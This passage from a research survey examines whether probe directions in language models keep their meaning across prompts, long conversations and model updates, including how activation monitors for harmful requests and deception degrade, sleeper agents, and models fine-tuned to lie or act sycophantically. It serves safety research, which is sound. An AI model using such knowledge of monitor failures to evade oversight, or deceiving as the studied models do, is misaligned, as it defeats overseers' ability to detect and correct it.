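| One fixed range, used for the fit | Lower bound | 94% | 94% |
| A new range | Lower bound | 95% | 95% |

The best IIA over all layers and positions could stay high even if the variable moved to a different layer or position. Wu and colleagues therefore also compared the pattern of IIA across layers and positions with the original pattern. The correlation was 0.99 with unrelated text in front, 0.94 for the new range and 0.87 for the new answer words. Leaving out the last token in the top three layers raised the 0.87 to 0.92. At that point in the network, the model has probably begun to merge the result of the price check with the answer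 word, so a patch also carries over part of the old answer.

The patches also worked on 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, where IIA was still 71%. The test can give a negative result, since IIA for the accidental subspace from the untrained model dropped to 0% on every changed prompt. But all these prompts contained the same question about a price, so they show only that the subspace kept its role when its surroundings changed within the same task.

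### One sum behind four tasks

Feucht and colleagues changed the task itself, running DAS on Llama-3.1-8B separately for additions and for questions about months, weekdays and hours. In all four tasks, the model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18. If the model computes "six months after August" as 6 + 8, it should also be able to use the result in an addition prompt, and to use a result from an addition prompt in the month question.

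Patching from "6+8=" into any question about months should therefore produce February, because 14 is two more than a full year. Such patches gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers correctly without a patch. In the opposite direction, patching from "six months after August" into an addition prompt should give 14. More than 60% of these patches gave the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, and none gave a month. The extra 100 may appear because the model never sets the hundreds digit for the small sums in calendar questions. Even when the model named the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the patch gave the right sum in 63% of cases.

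The same value thus leads to "14" after one prompt and to "February" after another. Someone who looked only at the output would find a different effect in each task. The effect is the same one step earlier, because the later layers receive a sum in both tasks and then convert it into the kind of answer the prompt requires.

This is better evidence for a shared code than for one fixed subspace. The patches replaced the values in both tasks' subspaces together, so they don't show that either subspace works by itself outside its own task. A stricter test used probes fitted only on addition, which decode the sum as a set of angles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Feucht and colleagues set these angles to a new sum in the calendar tasks. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. The answers moved toward the target in every task, but the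 researchers had to scale the features to ten times their natural size, which takes the activations far from anything a prompt produces. Evidence from the model's wiring supports the same conclusion and depends less on extreme interventions. Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, compute the sum in all four tasks and write to the directions that the addition probes found.

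### Probes that respond to wording

Probes for malicious requests do much worse under new prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one collection of harmful questions and one of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same collections, but only 0% to 43% on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests. The probes still recognised 79–95% of new harmless instructions. Part of the drop may come from the classification threshold, since accuracy on harmful prompts alone doesn't measure how well the probes rank them against harmless ones.

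A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts but keep their sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged 63–92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts, the probes classified 83–100% of them as harmless. Alarming words also affected the probes, which flagged 40–80% of innocent questions such as "How to kill a Python process". Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original collections of prompts.

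The direction for harm apparently encoded phrasing and vocabulary from the start and continued to do so when they no longer went together with harm, so its role did not change. When asked directly whether a prompt was safe, three of the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. They can evidently judge harm, but they may do so only when prompted to, and at a different token from the one the probe examined.

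Formatting alone can also break a probe. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) fitted a probe for truth on plain statements, then tested it on new statements placed inside the markers that separate chat turns. In layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, the frozen probe fell to chance. In layer 56 it still had an AUC of 0.92, though its scores had shifted. Refitting the probe for every prompt would hide this failure. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) did refit its probes, for 26 prompt templates on three older models. The information available to a probe changed with the template, but templates that suited the task didn't consistently provide more of it.

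### A direction that reverses during a conversation

The most striking case of instability is in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. In this January 2026 paper, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind followed a direction for factuality through long conversations with Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions on general topics, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half. Each question appeared once with "Yes" and once with "No" already filled in as the model's answer. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations at that word to predict whether the answer was correct.

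For a question q with correct answer a⁺ and incorrect answer a⁻, let φ be the probe's score. The margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

If the correct answer scores 3 and the incorrect one −2, the question contributes the difference, 5. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question contributes −3, and the probe ranks the wrong answer higher. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels out. One of the conversations pushed all scores toward "not factual", which would make a fixed threshold unreliable, but the order of the answers also reversed.

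The first test was a short exchange about "opposite day". The user asked for the opposite of every real answer, and the model gave two examples, one of which was that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on unrelated science questions shrank after the first instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction for ethics, fitted in the same way, also reversed. The simplest explanation is that these directions represented the answer the model was supposed to give. Without an unusual instruction, that is also the correct answer, so the two were the same in the training data.

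Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on questions asked with no prior text and after the opposite-day exchange, labelling answers by whether they were factually correct in both cases. They also chose a layer where the probe worked on general questions in every context, including the later conversations. Then they replayed two conversations that Gemma had not written. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god.

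In both conversations the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic became negative. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting a denial of conscious experience as correct.

| Questions about | No prior text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
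| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The margin reversed in much the same way when Gemma wrote its own replies to the user's side of the consciousness conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

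Stories had much less effect than the conversations. After Gemma appeared to have written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the sun hardly moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved the margin somewhat more.

The reversal appeared in nearly all layers from about a third of the way up, wherever the probe could identify general facts. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change, perhaps because it makes less use of long contexts. The opposite-day reversal also appeared in Qwen3 14B, for both factuality and ethics. That model couldn't be used to test the longer conversations, because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without those conversations. The conversation results therefore come from one model family and a handful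 of scripts.

### Did the role change, or only the value?

In the chakras conversation, the direction may have stopped representing factuality, or it may have represented something about the speaker all along, and the speaker changed. To decide between these explanations, we have to separate what is true, what the speaker accepts as true and what the speaker would say. "Accepts" describes the character the model is playing, not necessarily the model itself. On opposite day, a speaker accepts that the sun is larger than the Earth but says it is smaller.

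| Context | Is the correct answer true? | Does the speaker accept it? | Would the speaker say it? | Margin with the refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |
| Opposite day | Yes | Yes | No | Positive |
| Chakras conversation, question about chakras | Yes | No | No | Negative |
| Chakras conversation, question about science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Positive |

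Only the column for what the speaker accepts matches the margin in every row. If the direction represents what the speaker accepts, it kept its role throughout, and "factuality" was too narrow a name for it.

A little algebra shows why the refit couldn't prevent this. Suppose the network represents the three properties separately, and the probe's score for an answer is

φ = aT + bV + cS

where T is 1 if the answer is true and −1 if not, V does the same for what the speaker accepts, and S for what the speaker would say. Each question then contributes

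- 2(a + b + c) with no prior text,
- 2(a + b − c) on opposite day, and
- 2(a − b − c) for a question about chakras in the chakras conversation.

Training on the first two contexts pushes c toward zero. But a and b appear there only as a sum, so the training data doesn't determine how the weight is split between truth and the speaker's view. With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, the contributions are 6 in both training contexts and −2 in the conversation. The probe works in both training contexts but reverses in the conversation, even though all three properties keep the same directions.

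Several results favour this reading. The general questions did not reverse, as they would have if the direction had turned around. In the two-sided argument, the context contains the claims of both sides, yet the margin follows whichever side is speaking. Stories contain plenty of false content, but the model is still writing as the author of a fiction. When Lampinen and colleagues added a final exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies, the margin moved substantially back, though not far enough to favour the correct answers again. They also attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a deeper change in the model's knowledge.

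In the final exchange, the margin for general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly. This result fits neither reading well. A critic of chakras should accept the same science as before, so the direction probably also carries something else, perhaps confidence.

### Truth and speaker under the same prompt

If truth and the speaker's view have separate representations, a suitable probe should detect truth whoever is speaking. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing this directly. The researchers gave three models one-sentence instructions to play characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or an official from Orwell's *1984*, and collected 1,486 false answers from each model. They paired each false answer with the true answer that the same model gives as an ordinary assistant.

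In the easier version of the test, each answer follows the instruction that produced it. Only the characters give false answers, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. In the harder version, the true and false answers both follow the character's instruction. A probe that tracks what the speaker accepts should rank the false answer higher and score below 0.5.

The researchers ran eight existing probes and one of their own. They trained theirs on simple facts, including questions where following the instruction means answering wrongly, such as an instruction to reply "No" to every question. This training resembles the opposite-day refit. They also built a test in which the correct answer breaks a formatting rule and the incorrect one follows it. The figures below are AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

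| What the probe was trained on | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction | Correct answer breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Simple facts, some with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

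Two of the older probes fell below chance when both answers followed the same instruction. The last column shows that even the probe trained on plain statements partly measured obedience, since it strongly preferred a wrong answer in the requested brackets. The new probe still separated true from false. It also scored 1.000 on a test where the prompt gives the speaker a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13. In the equation above, a must therefore be larger than b for this probe.

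It never fell below 0.900 in any of the three models. So Gemma 3 27B, the model in which factuality reversed, also has a direction that mostly keeps tracking truth when the speaker changes, at least after a one-sentence instruction. Long conversations may be different, because the character has already defended its view several times in the model's own voice. Von Klinski and colleagues leave such conversations to future work.

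Their harder test also has a weakness that yes/no answers avoid. The true answers come from an assistant and the false ones from a character, so they differ in tone. One true answer cites "overwhelming evidence and expert consensus", while in its false counterpart the character calls it obvious that the Moon landing was faked. A probe could therefore score well by detecting the assistant's tone. The formatting and private-belief tests make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because their paired answers have the same style. But on Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for misleading cues and still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction, so some cue that the researchers had not identified was still misleading it.

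Sturgeon and colleagues found a similar separation with historical figures. They told Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as Darwin, then compared false statements the character would have accepted with false statements he would have rejected. The truth probe scored the accepted statements as false, though slightly less false than the rejected ones. The direction that distinguishes the two kinds had a cosine of −0.003 with the truth direction, no more overlap than unrelated directions would have. Most of these measurements came from statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading them rather than asserting them. Placing the statements in the model's own turn did not significantly change the results.

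Deference to a user also seems to have a separate direction. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that pushing Gemma-3's activations along a truthfulness direction made its answers more accurate, both at first and after the user had replied, but the model abandoned answers under pressure from the user about as often as before. Pushing along a separate sycophancy direction made it abandon them much less often. A model can therefore change what it says without a corresponding change along its truthfulness direction.

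### Steering that works backwards

The scores at the answer word don't show what the factuality direction does in the model, because the answer is already in place by then and the activation can't have caused it. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that asking the question may affect which role the model plays. They also do not establish what mechanism produces the reversal.

They did run a causal experiment on a different direction, taken from the token just before the answer. They fitted it to predict whether the true answer was "yes", again using questions asked with no prior text and questions asked after the opposite-day exchange. With no prior text, pushing the activation along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to questions on either topic. After the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma more likely to answer "no" to questions about chakras.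 After the consciousness conversation, it still made Gemma more likely to answer "yes".

This reversal is the best evidence that a role can change. If the direction represented the answer that the current speaker accepts, a push toward "yes" should produce "yes" in any conversation. The result makes more sense if the direction represents the true answer and later layers invert it for a speaker who denies the truth. The training data would favour such a direction, because on opposite day a true "yes" has to lead to the output "no". The same inputs would then still set the direction's value, but half of its role would have changed because its effect on the output would have reversed.

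The reversed effect may instead be an artifact of steering, which adds a fixed vector whatever the activation already contains. After a long conversation, this may produce an activation that no natural input would cause. Only one of the two conversations gave a reversed effect, so it is too early to choose between these explanations. But a successful test on short prompts is not enough to show that steering will work as intended in long conversations.

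### Tools that assume fixed meanings

Sparse autoencoders build an assumption of stability into their training. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, make it explicit. The standard method minimises

(1/T) Σ ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖² + λR(zₜ)

over the tokens t = 1 to T of a text. Here xₜ is the activation, the columns of D are the learned directions, zₜ says how strongly each is active, and R penalises having many active at once. The penalty treats each token separately and in the same way. In statistical terms, it assumes that the active features at one token are independent of those at the others, and that a typical activation needs as many features at the end of a text as at the beginning.

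Activations in the two language models that Lubana and colleagues examined violate both assumptions. The number of dimensions along which they vary grows with the length of the preceding text, and the previous 500 tokens account for up to 80% of the variance of the current activation. The researchers prove that an autoencoder must describe some neighbouring activations with different sets of features if it allows fewer active features than the activations' local number of dimensions. A feature can then switch off even though the property it seemed to represent is still present. This would look like a change of meaning in the model to a researcher following that feature through a conversation.

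Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier text and a new part at right angles to the first. Only the new part has to consist of a few independent features. In dialogues, the predictable part follows smooth paths that distinguish the user's turns from the assistant's. It should therefore hold most of the information about who is speaking, which would make the method useful for studying the reversals in Gemma.

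However, these measurements describe how values are distributed over a text, not what the directions mean. A direction for "this text is in French" would have almost the same value at every token of a French novel, which would violate the independence assumption even though the direction's role never changed. Lampinen and colleagues cite this work to support their warning about sparse autoencoders, but their own experiments used probes, so they don't show whether autoencoder features change meaning during such conversations.

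### An experiment that would decide

The existing contexts never completely separate truth, the speaker's view and what the speaker says. A fuller experiment would replay one long conversation and then have either the believer in chakras or a sceptic answer, sometimes sincerely and sometimes under the opposite-day rule. The three properties would then be as follows for the correct answer to a question about chakras.

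| Who answers | True | Speaker accepts it | Speaker says it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer, sincerely | Yes | No | No |
| Believer, on opposite day | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sceptic, sincerely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sceptic, on opposite day | Yes | Yes | No |

The average margin over the four cases would measure the weight a probe gives to truth, and the differences between cases would measure the weights it gives to the other two properties. Running the refitted probe from Lampinen and colleagues and the probe from von Klinski and colleagues on the same short answers would also show whether the probes measure different things or the conversations were harder than the one-sentence instructions.

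To test the subspace's causal role, the researchers would have to intervene before the model answers. They could fit a subspace for the speaker's view on short prompts, freeze it, and patch its value from a run where the sceptic is about to answer into one where the believer is. Copying a naturally occurring value is less likely to create an artificial state than adding a fixed vector, but it still could. If the conversation changed the subspace's value but not its role, the believer should now give the sceptic's answer, and the reverse patch should have the opposite effect. If the probe's score changes as intended but the answer stays the same or moves the wrong way, later layers no longer use the subspace as they did on the short prompts.

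## Can a probe fitted to one model version be used on the next?

A probe that passed every test on one version of a model may not match the next version's activations. In October 2026, Tsatsos compared frozen and refitted probes for harmful requests, using four base models and two successors of each.

### Four base models and eight successors

Each base model had two successors. One was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by training the base model on 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model. The other was a chat model that the base model's developer made by instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

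Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both classes contain the same alarming words. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping each kind of safe prompt with its unsafe counterpart. He trained on seven groups, tested on the eighth and repeated this so that each group was tested once, choosing the layer using only the training groups. He also tested the probes on 1,319 OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not and 655 toxic OR-Bench prompts, none of which he used for training.

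| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC, old probe on base | AUC, old probe on successor | AUC, successor's own probe | Change in old probe's AUC on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | +0.042 |
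| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | +0.011 |

The frozen probe's AUC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. It often rose because the successors separate the two classes slightly better than their bases do, as measured by probes fitted to each model. The angle of rotation did not predict the change in AUC. Retraining the probe after a 35° rotation would have raised AUC on XSTest by at most 0.033.

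The usual confidence intervals for these averages are too narrow, because any two of the eight test rounds share six of their seven training groups and their results are therefore correlated. Even those intervals include a loss of 0.045 for the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In a check with one fixed layer per family, the distilled Llama lost only 0.019 on average but 0.125 on the group about historical events. Tsatsos also gave the chat models raw text, without the chat formatting an auditor would encounter in use.

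### Why more survives than the angle suggests

To compare the loss with the angle, Tsatsos converted each AUC into a separation, the distance between the class means in units of their spread. On the distilled models, the frozen probe kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that the successor's own probe achieved, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 that the cosine formula predicts for classes that spread equally in all directions.

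Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation lies at right angles to the probe's weight vector, where it doesn't affect the score. That can't be the whole explanation, because the formula already includes this effect. The shape of the clouds matters too. Suppose the successor's class means differ by a along the old probe and by b at right angles to it, and the prompts within a class have independent spreads σₐ and σ_b in those two directions. The old probe achieves a separation of a/σₐ, and the best new probe combines both differences. The share kept is

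1 / √(1 + (b/a)² (σₐ/σ_b)²)

When the spreads are equal, this share is the cosine of the angle, or 0.82 at 35°. If the prompts are twice as spread out in the new direction, the share at that angle is 0.94, because the noise limits the new probe too. If they are half as spread out, it is 0.58, so the damage done by the same rotation can range from slight to severe.

Another possible reason is that the successor's own probe falls short of the best direction, because it learned from only about 400 prompts in thousands of dimensions. That would raise the frozen probe's share. The evidence for the pattern is also limited to four distilled models. In the instruction-tuned models, the frozen probe's share was higher than the cosine in two families and lower in the other two.

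Distillation evidently turns most directions about as much as it turns the harmfulness direction. Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five came from splitting the eight prompt groups into two halves in every possible way, and the other three from whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first or was longer than average. In three families the harmfulness direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits, and in the fourth slightly less, by about 0.01 in cosine each time. The prompt-length direction turned further than the harmfulness direction in every family. Tsatsos compared only the controls' angles, so they don't show how well probes for those other properties would transfer.

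A preliminary run also included models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying examples to copy. Their activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, an angle of about 1°, compared with 16° to 38° for the distilled models. Because the activations had barely changed, the old probes' AUC on the reinforcement-learning models changed by no more than 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out for the same reason, and the results don't show that a probe would still work after reinforcement learning that alters a model more.

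### The words are the same in both versions

Both model versions read the same prompt and must represent its words, so a probe that detects alarming vocabulary rather than harm could still transfer perfectly. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier is therefore as important for transfer as it is for a single model.

The probes' lead over that classifier shrank from at least 0.15 in AUC on XSTest to as little as 0.03 on OR-Bench. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts that merely sound harmful. The signal that carries over from one version to the next is therefore partly the appearance of harm. On the distilled models, the ranking had hardly changed, but the same threshold flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts, which is the threshold failure that Shire and Kim described.

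### Small updates that break probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, got much worse results after much lighter training. He fitted probes for four properties to two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and froze the probes. He then updated the models by quantisation, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory, or by LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by learning a small correction to its weights and leaving the originals fixed. This gave 2,520 cases, one for each combination of model, property, update, layer and training sample.

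Duan counted a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more as a large drop. Large drops occurred in only 1.9% of the quantised cases, but in 43% of the LoRA cases and 54% of the cases that combined LoRA with a quantised base. About one in seven fine-tuned cases ended with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considered unusable.

Quantisation accounts for 16 of the 768 large drops, so his totals give the rate for each property after fine-tuning to within a few points.

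| What the probe detects | Median AUC before the update | Large drops after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information in a text | 0.848 | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests from the WildGuardMix collection | 0.946 | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations in synthetic prompts | 0.983 | 28–31% |
| Unsafe prompts in XSTest | 0.993 | 8–12% |

The most stable probe was trained on XSTest, which Tsatsos also used to train his. A probe trained on another collection of harmful requests might have transferred less well in his models. The OR-Bench results don't rule this out, because the probes there were trained on XSTest too. The experiments also differ in their choice of tokens and layers. Duan used the last token of a chat-formatted prompt and six fixed layers, while Tsatsos averaged eight tokens and selected a layer that worked well. Nobody has varied these choices one at a time, so the cause of the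 disagreement is unknown.

Duan refitted probes in 42 of the cases and recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so the information was still there, but in a direction the old probe no longer captured. Other LoRA runs with the same data gave similar losses, so the losses weren't due to one unlucky run. The probe for harmful requests lost performance mainly after safety training, and lost only 0.017 after privacy training. The probe for personal information lost 0.13 to 0.15 after each of three updates that he examined more closely. He suggests that such a narrow property may lie in directions where activations vary little and fine-tuning can easily displace it, but he did not test this.

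### Truth, refusal and refused answers

Probes for the truth of simple statements have transferred better. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with an intermediate fine-tuned version and the final chat model. It fitted difference-of-means probes to five sets of statements, on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested them on a sixth. Used on the later versions without refitting, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points lower and 3.8 points higher than the later version's own probe. On cities, it classified 95.9% of the chat model's activations correctly, against 94.7% for the chat model's own probe. Mistral models gave similar results. Vocabulary is a weaker explanation here than for harmful requests, because a word count can't detect that "Seattle is in France" is false.

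These probes can't distinguish a true statement from one that the model is about to call true. Each prompt contained four worked examples that led the model to answer "TRUE" or "FALSE", and the probe used the token just before the answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models answered truthfully in some contexts and untruthfully in others. Middle-layer probes fitted to the truthful contexts usually still gave the correct answer in the untruthful ones, but later-layer probes sometimes matched the model's untruthful output. A probe that works well on an honest later version could therefore fail on one that has learned to lie.

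Du and colleagues found that the refusal directions of the base and post-trained models had a very low cosine similarity, and that steering the post-trained model with the base model's direction mostly failed. They didn't test whether the base model's direction could still rank prompts, and the steering result doesn't settle that.

A successor can also represent a property differently even if the old probe does as well as before on its original test. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained probes on several kinds of true and false statements, then tested them on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 for probes trained the same way on the chat versions. Each version had its own probes, so the experiment doesn't show how well a probe fitted to the base version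 works on the chat version. But the gap means an auditor can't assume that a probe works on the same kinds of statements in both versions, so a probe could pass a retest on plain facts and still be nearly useless for detecting sycophancy.

Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, set a harder test, because the labels were the models' own answers and so could change along with the activations. They asked for numbers that chat models usually refuse to give, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. For each occupation, country, political figure or invented name, they took the activation from a neutral sentence mentioning it. They fitted a probe to predict the base model's answers from its activations, then applied it to the chat version's activations to predict that version's answers, which they extracted with prompts that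 get around refusals.

In tests on two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B, a probe fitted to the base model did about as well on the chat model as the chat model's own probe for many questions about countries and occupations. It often did much worse for political figures and invented names, though in many of these cases the chat model's own probe was also poor. The researchers reported results from the layer that scored best on the evaluation data, which favours both probes. They also measured success by correlation, which stays the same if every prediction is too high by the same amount. The results suggest that some numerical associations survive instruction tuning, but they don't justify using the predicted numbers without correction.

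*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) scores the attention heads of a base model for truthfulness and reuses the scores on models derived from it, including some that also process images. A head could keep its score even if the direction representing truthfulness inside it changed, so reusing the scores requires less stability than reusing a probe.

### When fine-tuning changes what the model believes

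A frozen probe's output can change because the direction it was fitted to has drifted or because the model now represents the facts differently. Both may have happened in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave models unusual habits, such as promoting themselves, by training them on synthetic documents that described an invented company and its AI system as if they were real. In the usual method, which they call native training, the chat model is trained directly on the documents. In their alternative, grafting, they train the base model on the documents and add the resulting weight change to the chat model.

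A truth probe was fitted to the unmodified chat model, using statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. The table gives the frozen probe's AUC in Qwen3-14B, averaged over four habits. The last column shows how well the probe separated real people, places and things from fictional and made-up ones.

| Version of Qwen3-14B | Facts as plain text | Facts in a chat | Real against unreal |
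|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.844 |
| After grafting | 0.991 | 0.949 | 0.753 |
| After native training | 0.980 | 0.899 | 0.649 |
| Native, then trained with rewarded and penalised replies to hide the habit | 0.981 | 0.913 | 0.751 |
| Native, then trained on good replies only to hide the habit | 0.993 | 0.949 | 0.907 |

The perfect score at the top overstates the probe's accuracy because it was measured on the probe's own training statements. On subjects left out of training, the probe reached 0.947. The later losses are small on plain text but much larger in a chat. Chat formatting alone lowered the score by 0.022 and native training alone lowered it by 0.020, but together they lowered it by 0.101. For the habit of being overly optimistic with certain users, the AUC in a chat fell to 0.835, and two repeat runs with different random seeds gave 0.842 and 0.827. Testing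 a new version only on the format used to fit the probe can therefore miss most of the loss.

The fall to 0.649 in the last column may partly reflect a change in which names the model treats as real, rather than a failure of the probe. When the researchers asked the natively trained model directly, it gave made-up names such as Orrenhaus Labs an average probability of about 59% of being real, compared with about 6% before. If the model now treats those names as real, a working truth probe should score them higher. The chat result for ordinary facts is better evidence of drift, because the documents gave the model no obvious reason to change its answers about those facts. A refitted probe would help distinguish between these explanations, but the tables include only frozen probes.

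Later training also reversed much of the change. After the model learned from good replies only, the old probe separated real from unreal better than it had in the unmodified model. Drift doesn't necessarily accumulate with each update, so an auditor can't tell how well a probe still works from the number of updates since it was fitted.

In Llama-3.3-70B, the probe's AUC for separating real from made-up entities fell only from 0.843 to 0.819 after native training. However, the gap between its average scores for the two groups shrank from 28.6 to 11.1 percentage points. The probe still ranked real entities above made-up ones almost as well, but the narrower gap would make a fixed threshold less reliable.

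### Lies in models trained to lie

Auditors would most like probes for deception to transfer, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The most favourable result concerns sleeper agents, which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. According to Tsatsos, Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that probes for sleeper agents worked across models with different hidden goals, provided the models shared a base model. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites a 2025 experiment that applied probes trained on instructed lies to models fine-tuned to deceive without instruction. The probes worked in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged. The paper also cites work in which training that rewarded deception made probes less effective.

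*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested a probe on a model that had been instructed to lie. The probe scored between 0.998 and 1.000 both when the model lied and when it gave the correct answer anyway, because the probe was detecting the instruction. Such a probe could transfer to any later version that receives the same instruction, even one that always ignores it and tells the truth.

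As a control, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, ran the original model over transcripts written by its fine-tuned version and computed the same scores. A probe that separates lies from honest answers equally well in both models may be responding only to the text, while one that does so only in the fine-tuned model is responding to that model's internal state. The wording of replies is a serious rival explanation for a probe's success. In one set of lies told by models that hadn't been fine-tuned to lie, checking whether a reply denied knowing the answer gave an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations.

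To control for wording, the researchers built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. They then tested it on models trained to conceal that they knew a user's gender. In Llama, it outperformed nearly all random directions by a few hundredths in AUC. It did not do so in Mistral, and results from other models fine-tuned to lie did not support it.

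A probe that seems to fail on such models may be correct. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, argue that many models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model has learned the false answer, a probe that finds no lie is right. Cooney and colleagues therefore built lying models whose beliefs they had verified. According to Al Zami and colleagues, detectors based on activations did much worse on these models too, so missing beliefs can't explain every failure.

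### Which combinations have been tested

The table covers frozen probes and directions, and leaves out experiments that fitted a new probe to each version.

| Property | Training between the versions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Distillation, instruction tuning | Ranking kept in four families, with probes trained on XSTest |
| Harmful requests | LoRA | Large drops in about half the cases with WildGuardMix, about a tenth with XSTest |
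| Personal information | LoRA | Large drops in more than four fifths of cases |
| Truth of simple statements | Instruction tuning | Accuracy close to that of a new probe |
| Truth of simple statements | Synthetic documents | Small losses on plain text, larger ones in a chat |
| Numerical associations | Instruction tuning | Good for many countries and occupations, poor for political figures and invented names |
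| Lying | Training to deceive | Success in some models, failure in others |

The largest gap in the evidence is reinforcement learning. Some of the chat models went through it as one of several training stages, but the only harmfulness test of models trained by reinforcement learning alone used the nearly unchanged models that Tsatsos set aside. Probes for personal information and high-stakes situations have been tested only with quantisation and LoRA, in two fairly small models. For refusal, the published comparison covers the angle and steering but not whether a frozen probe can still rank prompts. Most of these experiments also compare a model with a single direct successor. An auditor with last year's detector may face a model that has since been through several rounds of training, or one that the developer trained from scratch, which wouldn't share coordinates with the old model.

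## Does a subspace still do the same work after fine-tuning?

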